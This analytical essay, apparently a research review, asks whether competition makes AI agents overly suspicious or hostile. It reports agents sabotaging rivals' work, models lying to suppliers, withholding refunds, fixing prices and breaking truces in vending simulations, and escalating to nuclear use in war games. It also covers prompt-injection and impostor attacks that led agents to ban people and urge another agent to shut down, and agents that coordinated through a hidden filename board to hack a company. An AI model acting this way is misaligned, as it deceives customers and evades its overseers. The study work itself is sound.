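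Whether selection favors these dispositions depends on what the developer measures. If a developer counts only completed rewrites, a run that one agent wins by force counts as one success, while a truce in which every agent stops and waits for a human counts as none. That developer would keep the agents that lock others out, but one who also counted the damage to other people's projects might drop them.

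### Obstruction without malice

The agents correctly concluded that somebody was undoing their work and that it was no accident, but they raised a false alarm about their counterparts' intentions. Each counterpart was carrying out a legitimate order, and the obstruction was a by-product.

An agent that suspected hostility after ten minutes was mistaken, but once one agent had sabotaged another, the victim had good evidence of an attack. For example, an agent that found its account locked after an hour was right to suspect hostility. The same thing happens in a feud between strict tit-for-tat players.

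Anthropic's runs cannot measure judgement bias because every counterpart started out innocent, so an agent that trusted everybody would have looked perfectly calibrated. A proper test would include both faulty scripts and real saboteurs, and record each agent's estimate of hostility before the first act of sabotage.

It is also unclear how much of the sabotage depended on the misreading. The truces suggest it mattered, because agents often stopped fighting when they understood each other's orders. But the orders still conflicted, and an agent could have attacked simply to get its own version running. Mythos Preview considered cutting off its "real colleagues" because the alternative was an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Telling every agent about the others' orders at the start would separate the two explanations.

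Running all three agents on the same model may have made matters worse, because if one copy was inclined to blame a rival, the other two probably were too. Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A group of agents running on different models might include at least one that asked a question before blaming a rival.

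### A charitable default

Language models sometimes attribute less malice than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, to judge the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud. When the doctor reported it, all five models rated both self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague lower than human participants did.

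The gap was wider when the answers were free text. In a similar story set in an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

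Wu and Shi trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect each motive in Gemma. The internal signal for an intention to harm was about as weak as Gemma's ratings implied, so politeness does not seem to have lowered those ratings. For the good motives of duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the probe results implied.

Because the doctor is fictional, there is no true motive to compare the judgments with. The models may be too charitable, or people may be too cynical, as they were about strangers' trustworthiness in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's video experiments. Either way, the result makes it hard to attribute the fighting on Anthropic's server to a general tendency to assume the worst. Provocation may be a better explanation. A model that finds its own work destroyed has a reason for suspicion, much as Gemma did once the story mentioned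 a grudge. It is also a party to the dispute rather than an onlooker.

### The liar and the lone witness

Models that mistake a colleague for an enemy can still fail to notice a liar. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the liar eventually contradicted the honest scouts. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

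Accuracy fell as the lies became more frequent. The Sonnet models dropped to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to an ideal listener, which ignores the liar as soon as the contradictions expose it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) similarly found that models made poor use of a peer's track record and leaned too heavily on peers' opinions, even when these contradicted what the models knew. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome was not enough to correct this, and competition that rewards only results might not be either.

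Anthropic also had groups of four agents discuss two options, for instance in a hiring decision, and then vote. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

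Distrust only partly explains these failures. An agent may not share its decisive fact, or may mention it and then go along with the apparent consensus. But even an agent that speaks up can only change the result if the others take it seriously, which in these discussions meant believing one member against the rest.

Raising or lowering an agent's general level of trust cannot solve both problems. In each test one source disagrees with the others, but the scout who disagrees is lying and the group member who disagrees is right. Suppose an agent meets 20 lone dissenters, ten of whom are lying and ten of whom know something nobody else does. It makes ten mistakes whether it believes all of them or ignores all of them, and it averages ten if it believes a random half. If it instead checks how each dissenter's earlier reports turned out, and the check is right nine times in ten, it makes about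 two mistakes.

As with other threats, competition that penalised agents both for trusting hostile counterparts and for suspecting harmless ones should favour agents that are better at telling the two apart, rather than agents that are just more suspicious or more trusting overall. If it penalised only misplaced trust, as a market full of fraud might, agents that suspected everyone could do nearly as well.

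### Trust that follows a record

Some models adjust their trust based on what a partner has done. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which agents must pay to check each other's information. Four agents try to leave a locked room with a four-part password, and each knows one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part itself, or it can volunteer to enter a complete password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

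Three of the agents ran on the model under test, while a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates' answers with how often the same model checked when it remembered nothing from earlier games:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable partner | After the partner failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
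| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 learned to rely on a good partner in the escape game, although they failed to make peace on Anthropic's server more often than the other models. A model's behaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how suspicious it will be in another. The agents in the escape game shared a goal and could watch results accumulate over eleven games, while those on the server had conflicting goals and no history.

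After an early failure, the models also differed in which partners they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including members that had made no mistake. This was partly justified, because the agents never saw who had supplied a wrong answer and had to infer it from contradictions and deaths.

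Two failures in a row did more lasting harm to Sonnet's trust in its partner than two failures far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after consecutive failures, but only 24% when the failures were spread out. Chen suggests that agents remember earlier games as a compressed story, and that two adjacent failures fit the story of an unreliable partner better than two scattered ones. An agent on a shared server might likewise give more weight to two files lost in one morning than to two lost in a month.

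Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly ever reduced its checking, did worst in every scenario where the partner sometimes failed. In 99% of cases it died from the penalty for indecision, not from trusting a wrong answer. This result depends on the rules, which kill an agent whenever the team hesitates. If waiting were harmless, constant checking would cost the agent only coins.

Chen's scripted partner was unreliable but never hostile, and checking is a precaution that harms nobody. The experiment therefore measures how readily models take precautions, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have attacked.

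### Fear and greed in one payoff ranking

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), each agent chose in every period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A game without an attack ended after ten periods, but agents knew this in only one of the four conditions. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per condition against copies of themselves, for a total of 320 games.

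| Condition | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 79 of 160 (49%) |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Two agents, known end after ten periods | 100% | 132 of 160 (83%) |
| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% | 41 of 160 (26%) |

The last column is calculated from the number of attackers Chupilkin reports for each war. It matters most for the three-agent games. A third agent makes war more likely even if none of them becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% to 62%, so adding a third agent changed how the others behaved.

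GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games across the four conditions, and Sonnet in 32.5%. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game or in the one with messages, but it went to war in 30% of games with three agents and in every game with a known end. A developer who tested Sonnet only in the basic game would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was peaceful.

Given the payoffs, the attacks were not necessarily pre-emptive. Chupilkin told the agents that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while doing nothing. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma rather than a first-strike game, and an agent might attack out of fear or greed. One of GPT-5's explanations included both reasons.

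Swapping the two best outcomes would help distinguish fear from greed. If peace became the best result for everyone, a greedy agent would stop attacking, while a frightened one might continue. The experimenter could also remove the counterpart's ability to attack, as Simunovic and colleagues did in their button experiment.

Chupilkin classed 27.9% of the agents' written reasons in the basic game as precautionary or pre-emptive and 50.8% as attempts to sustain cooperation. Agents gave a reason in every period, and nearly all wars began in the first, so about 560 of the 666 reasons came from peaceful games. About 186 reasons were precautionary or pre-emptive, but the games that ended in war contain only 106 reasons of any kind. Models must therefore have given at least 80 of the precautionary or pre-emptive reasons in games where nobody attacked.

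When agents knew which period would be the last, many reasoned backwards from it. An attack in the tenth and final period has no later consequences, so both sides should attack then. Since peace will end then anyway, they should also attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. In 60 of the 80 games, war broke out in the first period. An agent that follows this argument will expect an attack even from a counterpart it doesn't consider malicious, as long as it assumes the counterpart can follow the argument too.

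First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could exchange messages, even though they could read each other's messages only from the second period on. The prospect of talking seems to have made the agents more peaceful, which makes it harder to argue that communication itself is a remedy.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, came closer to recording models' beliefs about an opponent than Chupilkin, whose agents never had to state how likely they thought an attack was. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at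 −95, to full nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

| Model | Average forecast of the opponent's move | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games that reached strategic nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43 points too low | 64% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 points too high | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 points too high | 79% | 29% |

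Gemini came closest to showing a judgement bias towards hostility, and Payne thinks this may explain its aggressive responses. But Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased, and it crossed both nuclear thresholds more often than Gemini did. GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression and still used nuclear weapons in most of its games. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that a model can escalate without overestimating its opponent's aggression. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that acted more aggressively.

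GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75%. In one game it was behind on the last turn and argued that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It could reach that conclusion from what it stood to lose by holding back, without seeing its opponent as more hostile. An agent that can earn credit from only one task has the same reason to keep fighting. Payne concedes that the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, some of which also described a more threatening enemy.

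Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that made the move knew when this happened. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

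Whether it was an error to blame an opponent's intentions depends on the opponent. Claude went beyond its announcements in 60% to 70% of its moves at the middle and upper levels. Even if 15% of all its moves at those levels were accidents, at least three quarters of the excesses were deliberate, so blaming Claude's intentions was usually right. GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded its announcements in only about 10% of its moves. Accidents were a much more plausible explanation for those excesses, so a well-calibrated opponent would have been less suspicious of GPT-5.2's intentions than of Claude's.

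One scenario closely resembled the ambiguous-counterpart problem. Each side was told that the other was preparing a massive first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against Gemini, Claude observed that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to prevent, so it opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn. By then Gemini had also seen its opponent use nuclear weapons, so the two models based their decisions on different evidence.

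### Group labels and implanted threats

Payne briefed the models that they faced a dangerous rival. A much weaker cue can make agents treat outsiders worse. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 64 agents to two groups and had each agent divide points between two others, choosing from 13 allocations that ranged from the most generous to one recipient to the most generous to the other.

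In one version, the middle option gave both recipients nothing, while the fifth gave the first recipient 4 points and took 5 from the second. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was about 6.7, close to the middle. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, the average shifted to 4.7, favouring the insider. The agents were willing to take more from the outsider than the insider gained. This bias grew over repeated rounds.

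This is favouritism rather than threat detection, since the outsiders had not acted and could not act. When Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared and the average returned to 6.7. Tests with human counterparts may therefore miss how a model treats other AI agents.

None of this establishes that believing in a threat leads an agent to attack. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested that link in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. Twenty-five agents, split into two arbitrary groups, lived in a virtual town for three simulated days. The researchers repeatedly inserted text into each agent's perceptions and memory, stating either that it felt threatened by the other group or that it did not. Some threats were to safety and resources, and others to values and traditions.

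A perceived threat to safety or resources made hostile acts more frequent. A threat to values had about half the effect, and added almost nothing when the material threat was already present. Hostile acts included fairly mild ones, such as disrupting a meeting and insulting the other group. Hostile acts became rarer over time, even though the threat remained in the inserted text.

Abdurahman and colleagues found that the underlying model represents threat and hostility separately. When they pushed its internal activity in the direction associated with hostility, the average hostility rating of its responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Pushing it in the direction associated with threat raised hostility only modestly. A model can thus represent a threat without becoming hostile to the same degree, which fits the distinction between suspicion and attack.

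Friendly contact between the groups was followed by fewer hostile acts in the next hour, regardless of what the agents believed. The contact arose spontaneously, so the drop may partly reflect that some agents were already inclined to be friendly. Still, the drop is consistent with the truces on Anthropic's server, where agents stopped fighting once they had dealt with each other directly.

The researchers chose Mistral models because they say popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. Their results show how a belief in hostility can affect a model with weaker restraints, and the effect may be smaller in other models. But Claude models readily sabotaged each other on the shared server, even though no one had implanted such a belief. Training that discourages a model from insulting a neighbour in a simulated town may do little to stop it from shutting down a rival's program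 during a coding task.

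## Evidence from commercial training and agents in use

In May 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a commercial model to withstand hostile agents, found that the training had side effects, and left the training out of the next version. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because outsiders tested both models in the same simulated business.

Claude Opus 4.7 received training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, this training contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty. Opus 4.8, which did not receive this training, behaved better in a simulated business but earned less. Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to the model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents.

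### Running a vending machine

The simulation, Vending-Bench 2, comes from the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that this version added adversarial suppliers and that the headline score is an average of five runs. In the competitive version, called Arena, several models run rival machines and can email each other.

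With reasoning effort set to the maximum, Opus 4.8 ended the year with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. At a lower setting the gap was much smaller, $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that this is because Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often and probably forgot more. The results at the lower setting are therefore better evidence of what the change in training did.

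Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of the lost income had nothing to do with trust. Opus 4.8 often left its vending machine mostly empty, charged far more than its rivals for a Coke, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

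Andon Labs had earlier caught Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview forming price cartels, lying about refunds, and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviors, Opus 4.8 showed only price fixing, and less often. In one run it agreed with its rivals to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned competitors of a price war if they undercut the agreed prices. When it declined to collude, its reasoning seemed to be about the risk of punishment rather than ethics.

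### Why the comparison settles little about suspicion

Anthropic removed practice in business and practice against adversaries together. Business practice could teach a model to lie in negotiations without making it warier, and practice against adversaries could teach it to spot scams without making it dishonest. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have to train the same base model four ways: with both kinds of practice, with each alone, and with neither. Other changes in training may also have contributed to Opus 4.8's better conduct, since it was more honest than its predecessor in ordinary coding work too.

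Opus 4.6 came before Opus 4.7 and showed much the same misconduct. Anthropic mentions Opus 4.7 as one example of a model with this training but does not say whether Opus 4.6 also had it. If Opus 4.6 did not, something else can produce the same behaviour.

Most of the misconduct was also dishonesty or collusion, neither of which requires suspicion. A cartel even requires some trust, because a member that keeps its prices high loses sales if the others secretly cut theirs. It would therefore be odd for Opus 4.7 to join cartels if training against adversaries had mainly taught it to expect betrayal.

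The prompt also encouraged ruthlessness by telling each model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation and used this to excuse its behaviour. A person might excuse ruthless play in a board game the same way, so the misconduct may not carry over to real businesses.

Resistance to scams is relevant to suspicion, but Andon Labs' figures cover only one of the two possible errors. They show that Opus 4.7 rarely trusted fraudulent suppliers but leave out how many honest ones it turned away. A model that refused every unfamiliar wholesaler would also lose nothing to fraud. Opus 4.7 can't have been that extreme, since it found suppliers and got good prices from them, but it could have been somewhat too suspicious and still have come out ahead.

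### More successful attacks, fewer false alarms

Tests of prompt injection provide better evidence about both errors. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey it. A miss here means following the hidden instruction, and a false alarm means treating harmless material as an attack.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 made fewer false alarms of this kind and disrupted fewer legitimate tasks. Overall, it was also somewhat easier to fool than Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of single attacks that succeeded when the models could reason first and had no additional safeguards:

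| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% |

In the web test, by contrast, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, but the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on Opus 4.8, which put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage.

Opus 4.8 therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed more real threats, which suggests a higher alarm threshold or lower estimates of hostility rather than a better ability to tell hostile agents from harmless ones. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the model became easier to fool because Anthropic had stopped training it against adversarial agents. If he is right, that training had probably made Opus 4.7 quicker to raise the alarm. This would be the most direct evidence so far that commercial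 training can have the effect the selection argument predicts.

There is little evidence for this, however. Anthropic does not connect the two changes and gives no figure for the false alarms. The tests record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a lower threshold from a judgement bias. The response to a suspected injection is to ignore it or stop work, which is a precaution, and nothing here suggests that Opus 4.7 was more willing to attack anyone.

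Anthropic considers the new balance an improvement, at least for coding. Whether it is an improvement depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent reads a million documents, of which 100 contain an attack. If the attack success rate rises from 2.3% to 7.0%, about five more attacks succeed. If the false-alarm rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, the agent avoids about 1,000 needless interruptions. The new balance is then better unless a successful attack does more than about 200 times as much harm as an interruption. With 1,000 attacks per million documents, that threshold drops to about 20 times. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic gives too little attention to the weaker results on computer use.

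Opus 4.8 became more trusting in some settings but not in others. It refused 95% of malicious requests to its coding tool, up from 91%, and completed about the same share of legitimate ones as before (92%), which suggests it got better at telling the two apart. When it operated a computer, though, it refused 82% of harmful tasks, down from 89%, because it was more willing to start work without questioning the purpose. A model may be wary of some counterparts and careless with others, such as a user giving an order, a web page with hidden text or a wholesaler offering a discount.

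### Honest winners and dishonest losers

If misconduct reliably raised earnings, competition would favour it even without any suspicion. Later Vending-Bench results are mixed on this point.

| Model | Best single-player result | Finished behind in Arena | Reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | GPT-5.5 | Invented quotes, unpaid refunds, price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing |
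| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | Invented quotes, price-fixing, a plan to make a rival dependent |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented quotes, price-fixing, broken truces, ignored refunds |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 when the two competed in Arena. Customers sent each of them hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented competing offers when it bargained with suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5's only misconduct was taking part in price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five later Arena runs in which GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude.

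GPT-5.5's success shows that a model can win without lying to suppliers or cheating customers. Opus 4.7 might not have earned as much if it had been honest, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

Andon Labs tested Fable 5 less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Fable 5 misbehaved more than Opus 4.8 but still lost to it in Arena. It lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer whose prices it could control. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference.

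Opus 5 combined misconduct with high earnings. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182, but attributes this single-player figure to the competitive version, Arena, where Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

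Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If the two received similar complaints, ignoring customers saved Opus 5 about $108 per run, but GPT-5.6 Sol still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. A simulation in which cheated customers stopped buying or sued would have rewarded a different policy.

Opus 5's broken truces are the behaviour in these tests that comes closest to attacks on other agents. It broke 11, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, it did not disclose this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. An agent might break a truce because it fears the other side will break it first, or because it sees a profit, and the published counts do not separate the two. Andon Labs had told the models to make more money than the others,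 and this relative goal rewards breaking a truce even without such fear. The truces also seem to have been agreements not to compete on price, so breaking them probably helped customers.

Five days before these results appeared, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. A developer can only remove behaviour that its own tests reveal, and Opus 5 behaved differently in a simulated market than in Anthropic's standard audits.

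### When agents believe too much

Outside such simulations, agents have often got into trouble by trusting the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had their own email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. All six used OpenClaw, a framework whose security advice warns against exposing agents to untrusted people. The researchers deliberately ignored this advice.

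In many of the failures, agents obeyed people who had no authority. Agents ran file commands for almost anyone who asked. One refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. Another, called Ash, disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret that a stranger had entrusted to it.

Ash also harmed innocent people because it was too trusting. A researcher persuaded it to save a link to a "constitution" for its chat server. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a table of banned members with invented offences, such as violence. Ash removed those people from the server. In another edit, the researcher declared a "security test day", and Ash sent another agent manipulative emails meant to make that agent shut itself down. After the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and made up an emergency in which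 a named person was threatening the owner. Ash sent the accusation to its entire mailing list.

In the last of these cases, and in the bans, Ash raised a false alarm because it believed an accuser. An agent that trusts the person it is talking to far too much can become far too hostile to everyone that person accuses. Making it more suspicious in general might reduce such false alarms, provided it also became more suspicious of accusations.

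Two agents named Doug and Mira were warier. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts on the chat service Discord and elsewhere. Both agents correctly refused to believe this, but they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which a real impostor would have controlled, and they rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered. If the story had been true, they would have treated their owner as an attacker and obeyed the impostor. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the two agents took each other's agreement as confirmation, even though both relied on the same Discord account.

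Doug later warned Mira that a researcher was probing their systems. The researcher had asked each of them to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. After the warning, Mira announced that it would stop carrying out such requests from the researcher. The warning was reasonable, since the researchers had set out to find weaknesses. Mira does not appear to have recorded the new rule in its memory, so the suspicion may not have lasted.

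Agents did not always react to an unfamiliar counterpart with alarm. In one case, an agent found its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code so the two could compare. Posting the code publicly was unwise, but the agent was trying to cooperate with an apparent stranger.

The study can't show that false alarms are rarer than misses. The researchers looked for ways to exploit the agents, which is more likely to uncover misplaced trust than misplaced suspicion, and they did not try to estimate how often either occurs.

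### Deference between agents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three security incidents that also involved unwarranted trust between agents. In the first, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They coordinated through a hidden message board made of filenames, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important part in this deference. For the evaluation, OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

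In the second incident, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In the third, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents, none of which detected the overall campaign.

The failures in these three incidents were missed threats, and more suspicion might have prevented some of them. No agent attacked another after mistaking it for an enemy. An agent that questioned why its peers were breaking into another company would have been more useful than one that joined in. Anderson notes that there is so far no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents tried to report or stop the others.

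Three prominent incidents are a poor guide to how often each error happens, because investigators look into successful break-ins but usually not into wrongly refused connections. If a company's security agent blocks a harmless agent, the blocked agent's owner may see only a failed request and assume a technical fault. To find false alarms, investigators would have to start from logs of blocked agents and work out which were harmless.

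Anderson also expects the balance of failures to shift as developers adopt new kinds of training. Fully cooperative training may produce more deference and collusion, while competitive training may produce conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents. Training an agent to resist exploitation might also make it hold more firmly to its current goal, which would make it harder for people to correct. Anderson cites Opus 4.7 as a warning and writes that its misconduct disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. This is a slight overstatement, because Opus 4.8 still fixed prices.

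### Which errors a business notices

A company that buys an agent to deal with suppliers wants it to avoid fraud, but the company also loses money whenever the agent turns away an honest supplier. Suppose a scam costs the company $500 and an honest deal earns it $50. The agent should refuse a deal once the probability of fraud exceeds 50/550, or about 9%. If an honest deal earns $200, the threshold rises to about 29%. Commercial pressure therefore favours suspicion most where a single fraud can wipe out the profit from many honest deals.

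A trial order changes this by limiting the possible loss. If the agent can lose at most $50 and would still gain $50 from an honest supplier, it should go ahead unless fraud is more likely than not. Payment on delivery or a refundable deposit works the same way. Companies that can use such arrangements have less reason to prefer suspicious agents, and a model that learned to ask for them could avoid most of Opus 4.8's losses without distrusting everyone.

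Businesses may still come to favour more suspicious agents, because paying a fraudulent wholesaler is a more visible error than turning away an honest one. The fraudulent payment appears in the accounts, and somebody will ask how it happened, but the accounts don't show the profit that an honest wholesaler would have brought. The selective feedback that keeps individual agents too pessimistic therefore also affects the manager who decides which agent to renew. A manager who compares only fraud losses would choose Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.8, whether or not Opus 4.7 turned away honest suppliers.

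Complaints give developers a reason to reduce false alarms, but mainly those that affect customers. A user whose harmless request is refused can complain to the developer or switch to a competitor. Anthropic accordingly measures how often its models refuse harmless requests, and it reports the lower rate for Opus 4.8 as an improvement. Its behavioural audit of that model has no metric for unfounded suspicion of other agents. If Claude wrongly rejects an outside agent, the agent's owner may not be an Anthropic customer and may never find out why the deal failed.

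Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.8 nevertheless shows that a developer can act against its immediate commercial incentive. The company dropped training that had helped its model earn more, because that training had also made the model dishonest. It said it was working on ways to restore the business skills while keeping the model ethical. Opus 5 then earned more than Opus 4.7 and again lied to suppliers, but people outside the company do not know how Anthropic trained it, so they cannot tell whether the old training had returned in some form.

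The pressure against false alarms could grow as agents trade with each other more often. If the same developer's model represents both the buyer and the seller, needlessly refusing an honest supplier harms two of the developer's customers. That developer has more reason to prevent such refusals than one whose models mostly deal with other developers' agents.

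## Countermeasures and how well they have been tested

When Anthropic left the adversarial training out of Opus 4.8, the model raised fewer false alarms but lost more money to swindlers. A good countermeasure would reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. It might make peaceful and hostile counterparts easier to tell apart, limit the damage when an agent misses a threat, penalize agents for false alarms, or change which agents a developer keeps. Most tests so far involve accidental damage or selfish play, so they are weaker evidence about counterparts that intend harm.

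### Making counterparts easier to read

Agents often damage each other's work by accident. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding task in which one agent created a test file in a shared location and another replaced it. The first agent unknowingly used the wrong file. In another case, an agent replaced the shared copy of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, and later commands ran the altered version. An agent that discovered this would have good reason to suspect tampering.

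*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a method that could prevent some of these accidents. Each agent would declare which files and resources its task will touch, or a coordinating program would work this out, so that the program can find conflicts before any change takes effect. For example, one agent might delete a definition that seems unused while another adds a line in a different file that relies on it. An ordinary merge would report no conflict, but the code would no longer work.

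*AgentRoom* (2026) puts part of this idea into practice. Agents claim files, post their status and add to a shared log whose past entries they cannot edit. Pairs of agents working this way largely avoided writing a bare outline and quitting, a common failure of single agents. This shows a gain in productivity, but not whether the agents suspected each other less. A hostile agent could also claim files it did not need or post a false status. An operating system's record of which agent changed each file would be harder to fake, and could serve as the common account that Boyd and Mathew's arbitration requires.

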